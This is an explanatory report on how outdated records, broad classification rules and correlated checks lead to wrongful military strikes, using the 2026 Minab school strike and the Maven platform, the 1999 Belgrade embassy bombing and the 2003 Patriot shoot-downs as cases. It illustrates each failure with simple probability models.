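# How flawed world models produce harm in automated target identification

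## How military targets are identified, and where the picture of the world comes in

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will act against, ranking those choices, and matching a weapon or other response to each. Target identification, one part of this process, means deciding that a detected object or person is a particular military target. A radar can detect an aircraft from far away without showing whether the aircraft carries bombs or passengers. Its operators use records, rules and their own reading of the situation to identify the aircraft. If any of these is wrong, a weapon can hit the wrong object or person even when it works perfectly.

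The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US targeting doctrine, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. It may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. A camera records a building's shape, size and heat, but what people use the building for is harder to see. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, functional characteristics "most often cannot be directly observed", and analysts may need a good deal of inference, even speculation, to reach a plausible conclusion. The lawfulness of a strike therefore often depends on a judgment about function that analysts have usually inferred rather than observed.

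### The world model

"World model" here means the stored and inferred information that a targeting decision relies on: what is where, who is who, and what they are doing. (Machine learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for a simulation of a program's surroundings that the program has learned from data.) It consists of site records, sensor tracks, scores assigned to people, and operators' beliefs, and no single computer holds all of it.

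Site records describe fixed places with coordinates, photographs and a code for the site's function. In 2016, the US kept these records in the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency managed. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only authorized user accounts could create, change or delete the controlled records, and other producers had to send a change request to the responsible office. This protects the database from careless edits, but it also means that an analyst who notices a mistake may not be able to fix it directly.

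A sensor track is a series of detections that a computer or an operator has joined into the path of one object. Joining them means guessing, usually correctly, that the blip on the screen now is the same object as the blip ten seconds ago. When the sensor loses the object, the crew have to find it again, and they may pick up a different one.

A person's score measures how closely their phone use, contacts or movements resemble those of known fighters. Inferring that someone belongs to an armed group goes furthest beyond what sensors record, because membership has no shape or temperature that a sensor could detect.

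Operators' beliefs are what the analysts, crew and commander think is happening. They aren't stored in any database, but they influence how people read records, tracks and scores. A crew that expects an attack will interpret an approaching aircraft differently from a crew that expects an airliner.

### From detection to strike

US doctrine organizes targeting into a six-phase cycle, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The cycle includes a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) for use during operations. Steps overlap and repeat. In plainer terms, the steps are detect, classify, identify, nominate, vet, approve, strike, and assess. In a hypothetical case, satellite photographs show trucks coming and going at a walled compound.

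At detection, a sensor picks up the compound. The system stores an image, a position and a time, and infers very little. Software or an analyst decides whether to examine the compound further. To classify it, a person or program compares the image with stored examples or rules and decides what kind of thing it is, say a military vehicle park rather than a haulage firm. Identifying it means making a more specific claim, such as that it is the vehicle park of a particular enemy brigade. Doctrine requires a "positive identification" based on the target's characteristics, by means such as visual recognition, electronic signals and identification-friend-or-foe systems. The crew or staff may also reach no answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's scheme allows "unknown" as a result of the find step, and the prescribed action is then to keep looking.

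A command or agency then nominates the compound for development as a target. Staff open an electronic target folder and add imagery, an account of what the compound does, the intelligence behind that account and, later, exact aimpoints. Much of this material is inference, but it is stored alongside measured coordinates, and a hurried reader can mistake one for the other.

Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Intelligence agencies carry it out and state how confident they are in the target's description. In their 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", but allowed commanders to forgo it. Their 2018 doctrine made it an optional process for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use. It advised against vetting every target, because that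 would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases. This is a sensible use of limited resources, but commanders have no reason to request vetting when a wrong description looks right. Vetting is also meant only to clarify the risk, so commanders keep the authority to strike even if the result is unfavourable.

Approval, which the doctrine calls "validation", depends on whether attacking the compound would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the joint force commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides. If approved, the compound goes on one of two lists, depending on whether there are restrictions on how to attack it, and only then officially becomes a target. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.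 A second validation, for engagement rather than planning, comes closer to the time of the attack.

The lawyers work largely from the description in front of them. If the folder lists a school as a barracks, they can reach the wrong answer through faultless legal reasoning. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law) argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and the other explanations that would fit the evidence. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a warning, printed in bold in the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

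The strike needs an order and a weapon, and up to and during the engagement the force must keep checking what the object is. Afterwards, assessors normally estimate the damage, how well the munitions worked and any collateral harm, and recommend whether to strike again. If they estimate that the compound no longer functions as a vehicle park, they are assuming that it was one.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

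A deliberate target is one that planners list in advance, with time to build a target folder and schedule an attack. A dynamic target is one that forces find, or decide to strike, during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets. Planners can list a ship days ahead, and a bunker discovered this morning is a dynamic target even though it can't move.

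For a deliberate target, the main danger is that the world changes after the check. Under the 2016 standards, staff should keep monitoring listed targets but should re-vet one only if they have observed a significant change in its function, so this safeguard depends on someone looking. As a second safeguard, the standards let each joint force set its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind its listed targets, and a target that passes the limit is due for removal. Former officers told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that US Central Command maintains a list that has grown over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026 stood on a compound that had probably gone through this process.

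Data on dynamic targets is more recent but more limited. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may not describe such a target in as much detail before the strike. An aircraft that carries both the sensors and the weapon can take a target from first detection to attack by itself, with a much shorter coordination and approval process. Errors with dynamic targets tend to come from misinterpreting the data, either by assigning a track to the wrong class or by reading ordinary behaviour as hostile, and there is little time for anyone to object.

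### Four kinds of automation

Software can enter at nearly every step, and the phrase "AI targeting" runs together things that work, and fail, quite differently.

The oldest automated systems use fixed classification rules that engineers write in advance, and they do not learn from data. An air-defence computer, for example, compares a track's speed, height and heading with set thresholds and labels it a missile or an aircraft. Image-recognition systems learn from labelled pictures to find vehicles or launchers in new footage. Their weak point is distribution shift, a difference between the pictures they learned from and the ones they process in use. Programs that score people search large stores of personal data for those who resemble known fighters. Data-fusion platforms combine many feeds into one display and may recommend actions.

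*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classifies several systems now in use as decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. Its examples include Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants; Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data; and the American Maven Smart System.

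### The Maven Smart System

Maven, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting and data-fusion platform. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it goes back to a 2017 Pentagon project to sort drone footage by computer vision. It now takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources. In late 2024 it gained Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that could scan and summarise documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

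Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands. Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Many of these users never choose a target. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's present uses.

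The software's appeal for targeting is speed. Kahn and colleagues note that, before 2026, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate measures how fast the force worked through its targets, not how many of them the software discovered, and many of the fixed sites probably came from the older lists.

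Officially, Maven leaves every decision to a person. In Stanley's description, which Klare reports, it produces a common picture of the battlefield, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action that specify the munitions. Users can also have it list targets by type and rank them by importance. A person then decides with a click. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, also describes tools that sift data so that leaders can decide faster, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wants to remove people from the chain altogether. These accounts may all be accurate, but they still leave a good deal to the software, because the person relies on a picture Maven has assembled and a ranking it has proposed.

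Fusion also removes a crude cross-check. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Working across eight screens was slow and irritating, but an officer could see when two of them showed conflicting information. A single display shows such conflicts only if its designers chose to include them.

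### How far a match should move a belief

However the picture comes about, someone has to judge how much a new piece of evidence is worth. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

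Suppose that one in a hundred compounds of a certain type is an enemy vehicle park, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. An image classifier flags 80 percent of the vehicle parks and 4 percent of the other compounds, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 80/4, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, so the probability that a flagged compound is a vehicle park is 20/119, or about 17 percent. Among 10,000 such compounds, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 vehicle parks and 396 of the 9,900 others, so 80 of its 476 flags are right.

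Those 396 are false positives, meaning civilian or friendly objects or people that the system classifies as targets. The classifier wrongly flags only 4 percent of innocent compounds, but 83 percent of its flags are wrong. Confusing these two rates is dangerous because the first can make the flags seem reliable.

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the class being searched for. On a stretch of front where half the compounds are vehicle parks, about 95 percent of the same classifier's flags are correct. A success rate from one place is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a place where real targets are rarer.

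A second flag from an independent source, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the odds from 20:99 to 400:99, a probability of about 80 percent. If the second source drew on the same photograph or the same old database entry as the first, its flag adds almost nothing, though on a fused display the two may look like agreement between separate sources.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the identifications it makes at 90 percent confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make a system useful, because one that gave every compound in the example a 1 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose among them. A system can also lose its calibration when the base rate or the conditions change. Measuring calibration requires establishing afterward what the targets really were.

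## Outdated records: the Minab school and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A correct entry in a military database can become wrong when people sell a building, divide it or put it to another use, and it stays wrong until someone edits it. Two American strikes, 27 years apart, resulted in large part from outdated entries. In Minab, in southern Iran, a missile hit a school that US target data still listed as military. In Belgrade in 1999, bombs hit the Chinese embassy, which US databases still placed at its former address.

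### The strike on the school

The United States and Israel opened their war on Iran on the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day. The Associated Press pieced together the hours that followed from video, satellite images and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, staff called parents to fetch their children. Some families had already left when explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound where the school stood. The school collapsed with children still inside.

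Even the time of the strike is uncertain. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites the provincial governor, who put the strike at about 10:45, and a father who said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile landed.

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths the day after the strike and later settled on 168, while The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who said at least 175 people had died. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador in Geneva put the number of students killed at 150. The judiciary's news agency said at least 110 schoolchildren were among the dead, but its separate figures for boys and girls, reproduced in Amnesty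 International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), add up to 120. The most careful public count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. Its researchers spent months matching names and identified 157 people: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. They put the full toll between 157 and 168.

The number of missiles is also in dispute. The Associated Press says only that "at least one" US missile hit the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iran's foreign ministry also says two. The father at the door heard three or four large explosions, but missiles were hitting the naval base next door at around the same time, so some of those explosions may have been there.

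The evidence points firmly to the United States, although President Trump at first blamed Iran. The United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawk missiles, and its military's preliminary inquiry found it responsible. CP24's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports the UN mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the base. If the mission is right, the missile hit its intended target, and the fault lay in its operators' belief about what stood at those coordinates.

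### A military building that became a school

The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. *The New York Times* found from satellite images that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The *Washington Post* found a wall in place from 2015 and separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016. Watchtowers near the building came down, and workers opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

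Analysts usually have to infer what a building is for, but here much of the evidence was visible from above. The school also had a website, and Albergotti notes that it turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings. The base remained in use, and Just Security treats its buildings as a lawful target. The planners needed to distinguish the school from the neighbouring base on the same block, but their data did not separate the two.

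That data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose database covers thousands of potential enemy locations. Either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was probably responsible for updating the Minab entry, but the *Post*'s source could not say which. When the entry reached Central Command, its code still marked the school building as a military target, and officers there used the entry to create the strike coordinates. Accounts of the label differ, though any of the reported versions would have made the building look like a target. One person told the *Post* that the building was listed as a factory, another knew of an arms depot target in the area, and later reports describe a naval facility.

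The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a matching account, saying that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery was not shared widely enough among staffs and agencies.

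For seven years, the United States had both correct and false information about the same building in Minab, and nothing forced anyone to reconcile the two. The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An outside analyst could only request a correction. The analyst who noticed a playground at the site in 2019 seems not to have gotten the entry changed, and the reason is not publicly known.

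A more automated system called MARS is supposed to replace MIDB, but it is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already pointed to long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

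The records were also neglected because Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting was a moribund profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

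### Why repeated review did not help

Staff looked at the Minab building several times after 2019 without updating the database. This matters because armed forces usually offer review as the safeguard against old records. A simple model shows when review works.

Let *r* be the share of sites that change use in a year, and let *t* be the number of years since anyone last checked a site's use against evidence and entered the result. Assume that the record was right at the start and that every site has the same chance of changing in any year. The probability that a site has kept its use for *t* years is then exp(−*rt*), and the probability that its record is wrong is

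P(wrong) = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

Suppose that 0.5 percent of sites change use each year and that the records are ten years old. Then *rt* is 0.05, and the probability that a record is wrong is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9 percent, so about 49 of 1,000 such records are wrong. After twenty years, about 95 are wrong. If 2 percent of sites change use each year, about 181 are wrong after ten years.

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how often Iranian sites change use. The model is also crude, because a missile silo is likely to stay a missile silo, while a building at the edge of a growing town may change use twice in a decade. Nor does a wrong record always endanger civilians, since a barracks that has become an ammunition store is still a military object. But the model shows that a yearly rate of change too low for anyone to notice in practice leaves dozens of errors in a long list of old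 entries.

Suppose a reviewer reads each of the 1,000 ten-year-old records and approves it because the description is complete and consistent. Nothing in the file indicates whether the site has changed, so the reviewer is as likely to approve an outdated record as a correct one. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds that a record is right remain 951 to 49 after the review.

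In the model, such a review leaves *t* at ten. It does update the "last reviewed" date, which can do harm because a later officer may mistake a recent date for recent knowledge. If ten annual approvals all rest on the same observation, the record is as doubtful as it would be with none, even though the approvals make the target look well established. The value of *t* falls only when new evidence about the site reaches the record.

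According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* reported that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. If the *Post*'s analysis of the site is also right, the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there by then, so the imagery showed a school and its age alone can't explain the mistake. The label was probably older than the imagery, and no one who looked at the imagery reassessed the building's function and corrected the label.

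According to Albergotti, the last check before a strike is supposed to catch outdated records. Reviewers who notice an anomaly can send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. But a reviewer has to notice the anomaly first, and one who sees a single image of a walled building beside a naval base, labeled as military, has little reason to ask for another. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison in this case.

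When the DIA's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping. In March, investigators had not yet established why this did not happen. Three people familiar with the process told the *Post* that the speed and scale of the campaign may have left older targets without updated vetting. Hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the final weeks, which probably made vetting harder. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is still unclear whether it requested vetting, which is optional.

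How much blame the failure deserves depends on how easily someone could have avoided it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake", arguing that US forces clearly did not take all feasible precautions. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the UN mission regarded the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. The public evidence supports at least the first judgment, because a correct identification existed inside the government, signs of the school were visible from space, and an internet search would have found the school.

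### The dispute over the software

Within days, people were publicly arguing about whether artificial intelligence had contributed to the strike. The earliest accounts mostly suggested that it had not. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who compile target lists and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Officials told *The New York Times* that investigators had looked at the software and thought a common human mistake was the more likely cause. A former senior defense official told the *Post* that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because US planners had prepared for a war with Iran for decades.

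In September, Bloomberg published a less favourable account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the places it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the finding, since the article lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI.

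The two accounts are compatible. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, probably well before Maven was involved. Maven then passed the entry on, but its recommendation, like a reviewer's approval, could not have made the entry more credible. If the software recommends sites that the database codes as Revolutionary Guard facilities, it will recommend a converted school with that code as readily as a working base. An officer who did not know this could easily have mistaken the recommendation for a second source.

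Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows Maven processing targets faster than people can validate the steps. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, which had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, but it explains this strike less well, because analysts had reviewed the building in earlier years, without time pressure, and still missed the school. A slower process would have given them one more chance to catch the error, but it is hard to say how good a chance. A fresh look at the site and a way to get the result into the record would have corrected the error.

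Accounts also conflict over what Claude, Maven's language model at the time, contributed:

| Account | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| The Decoder | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, from within Maven |
| The New York Times | Did not directly create targets, but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers |
| Albergotti | Scanned and summarised relevant documents |

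These accounts conflict, perhaps partly because "suggesting a target" can mean either finding a new site in imagery or retrieving an old one from a list and moving it up the ranking. The second meaning would fit the Minab site, but none of the accounts traces the school's entry through the language model. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the *Post*.

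David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nobody has produced evidence against this. Even if he is right, the person who approved the target was relying on the same false label.

### What the Pentagon has not released

As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings of the military's investigation nor announced a date for doing so. Much of the investigation was complete by early July, and Central Command was reviewing it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". Members of Congress demanded its release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, and Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date in October. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that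 senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections.

Because of the delay, almost everything public about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Several of them describe the same unpublished documents, so agreement among the news reports is weaker confirmation than it appears. The public still does not know who approved the target, whether anyone requested vetting, when the label was last based on an actual observation, or whether the DIA held better information that it failed to send.

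The administration has not directly accepted responsibility either. It came closest when Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

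The additions address the right weakness, because a listing on a public map comes from outside the military's own records and can contradict them. A map is also far more likely to show a school where there is one than where there isn't, so a listing has a high likelihood ratio. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Such a comparison would very likely have flagged the Minab school. This is the best argument for more automation in targeting, and Albergotti makes a version of it, arguing that a program that can search widely and quickly might have found what the analysts missed.

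Suppose, again only for illustration, that an automatic check flags 80 percent of wrong records and 5 percent of correct ones. Of the model's 1,000 ten-year-old records, 49 of which are wrong, it would flag 39 wrong records and about 48 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. It would pass the other 913 records, including 10 that are wrong but now have a fresh approval. That is an error rate of 1.1 percent, about what the model gives for records two years old. The check would therefore reduce errors about as much as making the records eight years newer, provided that somebody properly investigates all 87 flags.

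Those ten are probably not a random selection. Schools with websites and painted playgrounds leave traces that a program can find, but a family that has moved into an abandoned barracks leaves few. Recent traces of any kind are scarce in a country whose government has shut down the internet, as Iran's did on the first day of the war.

A second limit is that Maven cannot change outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. Suppose Maven flags a building and an analyst concludes from new images that it is a clinic. If the analyst records this only in Maven, the source entry still describes a military site. Planners who take targets directly from the database get the old label, as does anyone who later builds a new list from it. The correction protects the clinic only as long as every user consults Maven and the flag stays attached.

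That is similar to the Minab school's situation after 2019, when the correct information was in a tool separate from the database. It is still an improvement, because Maven is a much more prominent tool and many more people will see a warning in it. It would be better still if every confirmed flag created a correction that the responsible office had to accept or reject by a deadline.

Software that can edit the authoritative record by itself could wrongly change "school" to "barracks", creating the kind of error the checks are meant to catch, and every system that draws on the database would inherit it. A provisional hold on striking a building carries less risk. It delays action and may forfeit a military opportunity, but a person can lift it after a fresh look. Allowing software to place such a hold in the source database, while leaving any change toward "military" to people, would close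 much of the gap. The published descriptions of the new procedures don't indicate that the Pentagon has done this. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During the Kosovo war, the CIA proposed an attack on the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy instead, killing three Chinese citizens. In July 1999, CIA director George Tenet described to a congressional committee three failures that led to the error. Only one of them involved outdated information.

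The first error was in locating the arms agency. The CIA had its street address but needed its position on the ground. An officer estimated the position by comparing address numbers on nearby streets, and the result was the location of the embassy. This land-navigation technique can lead a person to roughly the right part of a district, but it is unsuitable for aiming a bomb, which requires the location of the exact building.

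Up-to-date records could still have prevented the attack. Staff searched military and intelligence databases for protected sites around the aimpoint and found none. The embassy had moved, but the databases still listed its former address, so the search could not have revealed it.

The third failure was that later reviewers relied on the same data. Some compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that came from the original estimate, so the two matched. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

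Such checks offer much less protection than their number implies when they rely on the same database. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same wrong target with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If their errors all come from omissions in one shared database, such as the embassy, then whenever one reviewer misses a wrong target the others do too, and the probability stays at one in ten. Adding a fourth reviewer who uses the same database would not reduce it.

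At Minab, the coordinates belonged to the site planners had in mind, but the site's use had changed, whereas in Belgrade the coordinates had never belonged to the arms agency that planners meant to strike. The staleness model fits the embassy's outdated address in the records but not the faulty estimate of the agency's location. Fresh satellite images would probably have helped more at Minab, because a playground is hard to mistake for part of a naval base, while an office building that houses diplomats looks much like one that houses arms buyers from above.

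In both cases, the records meant to protect the site were missing an entry. An accurate record of the embassy would have stopped the Belgrade attack despite the bad coordinates. An entry for the school on the no-strike list could have stopped the Minab attack despite the old target label. Keeping the target and no-strike lists separately can protect a site, because both have to be wrong before a strike goes ahead. This protection is weaker when both lists go out of date because nobody is checking the site.

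Tenet told the committee that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because his staff were spread thin. The complaint still applied a quarter of a century later. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office had been working to update it until Hegseth cut its staff.

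## Classification rules that fit the wrong object: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Minab and Belgrade strikes relied on records of buildings, whereas an air-defence crew has to identify fast-moving objects in minutes or seconds, using rules that engineers wrote beforehand. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, because the crews' screens showed enemy missiles. The computer applied its rule correctly to the Tornado, but the rule was broad enough to fit an ordinary jet coming in to land.

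### From radar echoes to a launch

Patriot is a mobile system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a battery as having one radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. The computer calculates an object's speed, altitude, heading and rate of descent from the successive radar echoes in a track, then compares these values with stored ranges for each class of object. A ballistic missile, for instance, is fast and follows a high arc. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions, so it flies towards the battery.

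The system also sends the object a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft with a working transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A missile never replies, so the system treats the lack of a reply as evidence that the object is hostile.

The result is a symbol on the screen and a label of friendly, unknown or hostile. A hostile label makes the object eligible for attack. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 field manual, told crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because they would have very little time to act once the computer had classified one.

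A simple threshold rule puts a track that barely qualifies in the same class as one that fits perfectly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked with the system for more than 35 years.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

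The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They checked for an IFF reply and got none. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, three minutes passed between classification and impact. Unlike the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, they read their display correctly, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

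The Board first criticised the classification rule's criteria, which were "very broad" because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Suppose that one missile dives steeply at 900 metres per second and another approaches in a shallow descent at 250. A rule with ranges wide enough for both will also fit a fast jet starting its descent. If the rule tests speed and angle separately, it will also accept combinations that neither missile produces. Adding more foreign missiles to the rule therefore reduces the risk of missing an attack but makes it more likely to classify an aircraft as a missile.

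The IFF check should have caught the error, but it failed too. The Tornado's Mode 4 worked when ground staff tested it before engine start, yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It also listed the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have mattered less, because a power failure in the transponder could have stopped Mode 1 replies as well.

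A missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly transponders fail more often. If one friendly aircraft in a thousand fails to answer, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favour of a missile. If one in ten fails to answer, the ratio is only 10. Repeating the query adds little evidence when the cause is a failed power supply, because the aircraft will stay silent.

Operating procedure left few other chances to notice the mistake. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the specific Iraqi ones or how to recognise a false alarm. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The planners who set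 the return routes had not taken the Patriot positions into account. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could not use it without knowing that theirs had failed.

The Board judged that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification was therefore provisional, but the crew treated it as final. However, waiting looks extremely dangerous to a crew that believes a missile is about to destroy its radar.

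### The F/A-18

In his last email to his family, Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy lieutenant, wrote that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot him down near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

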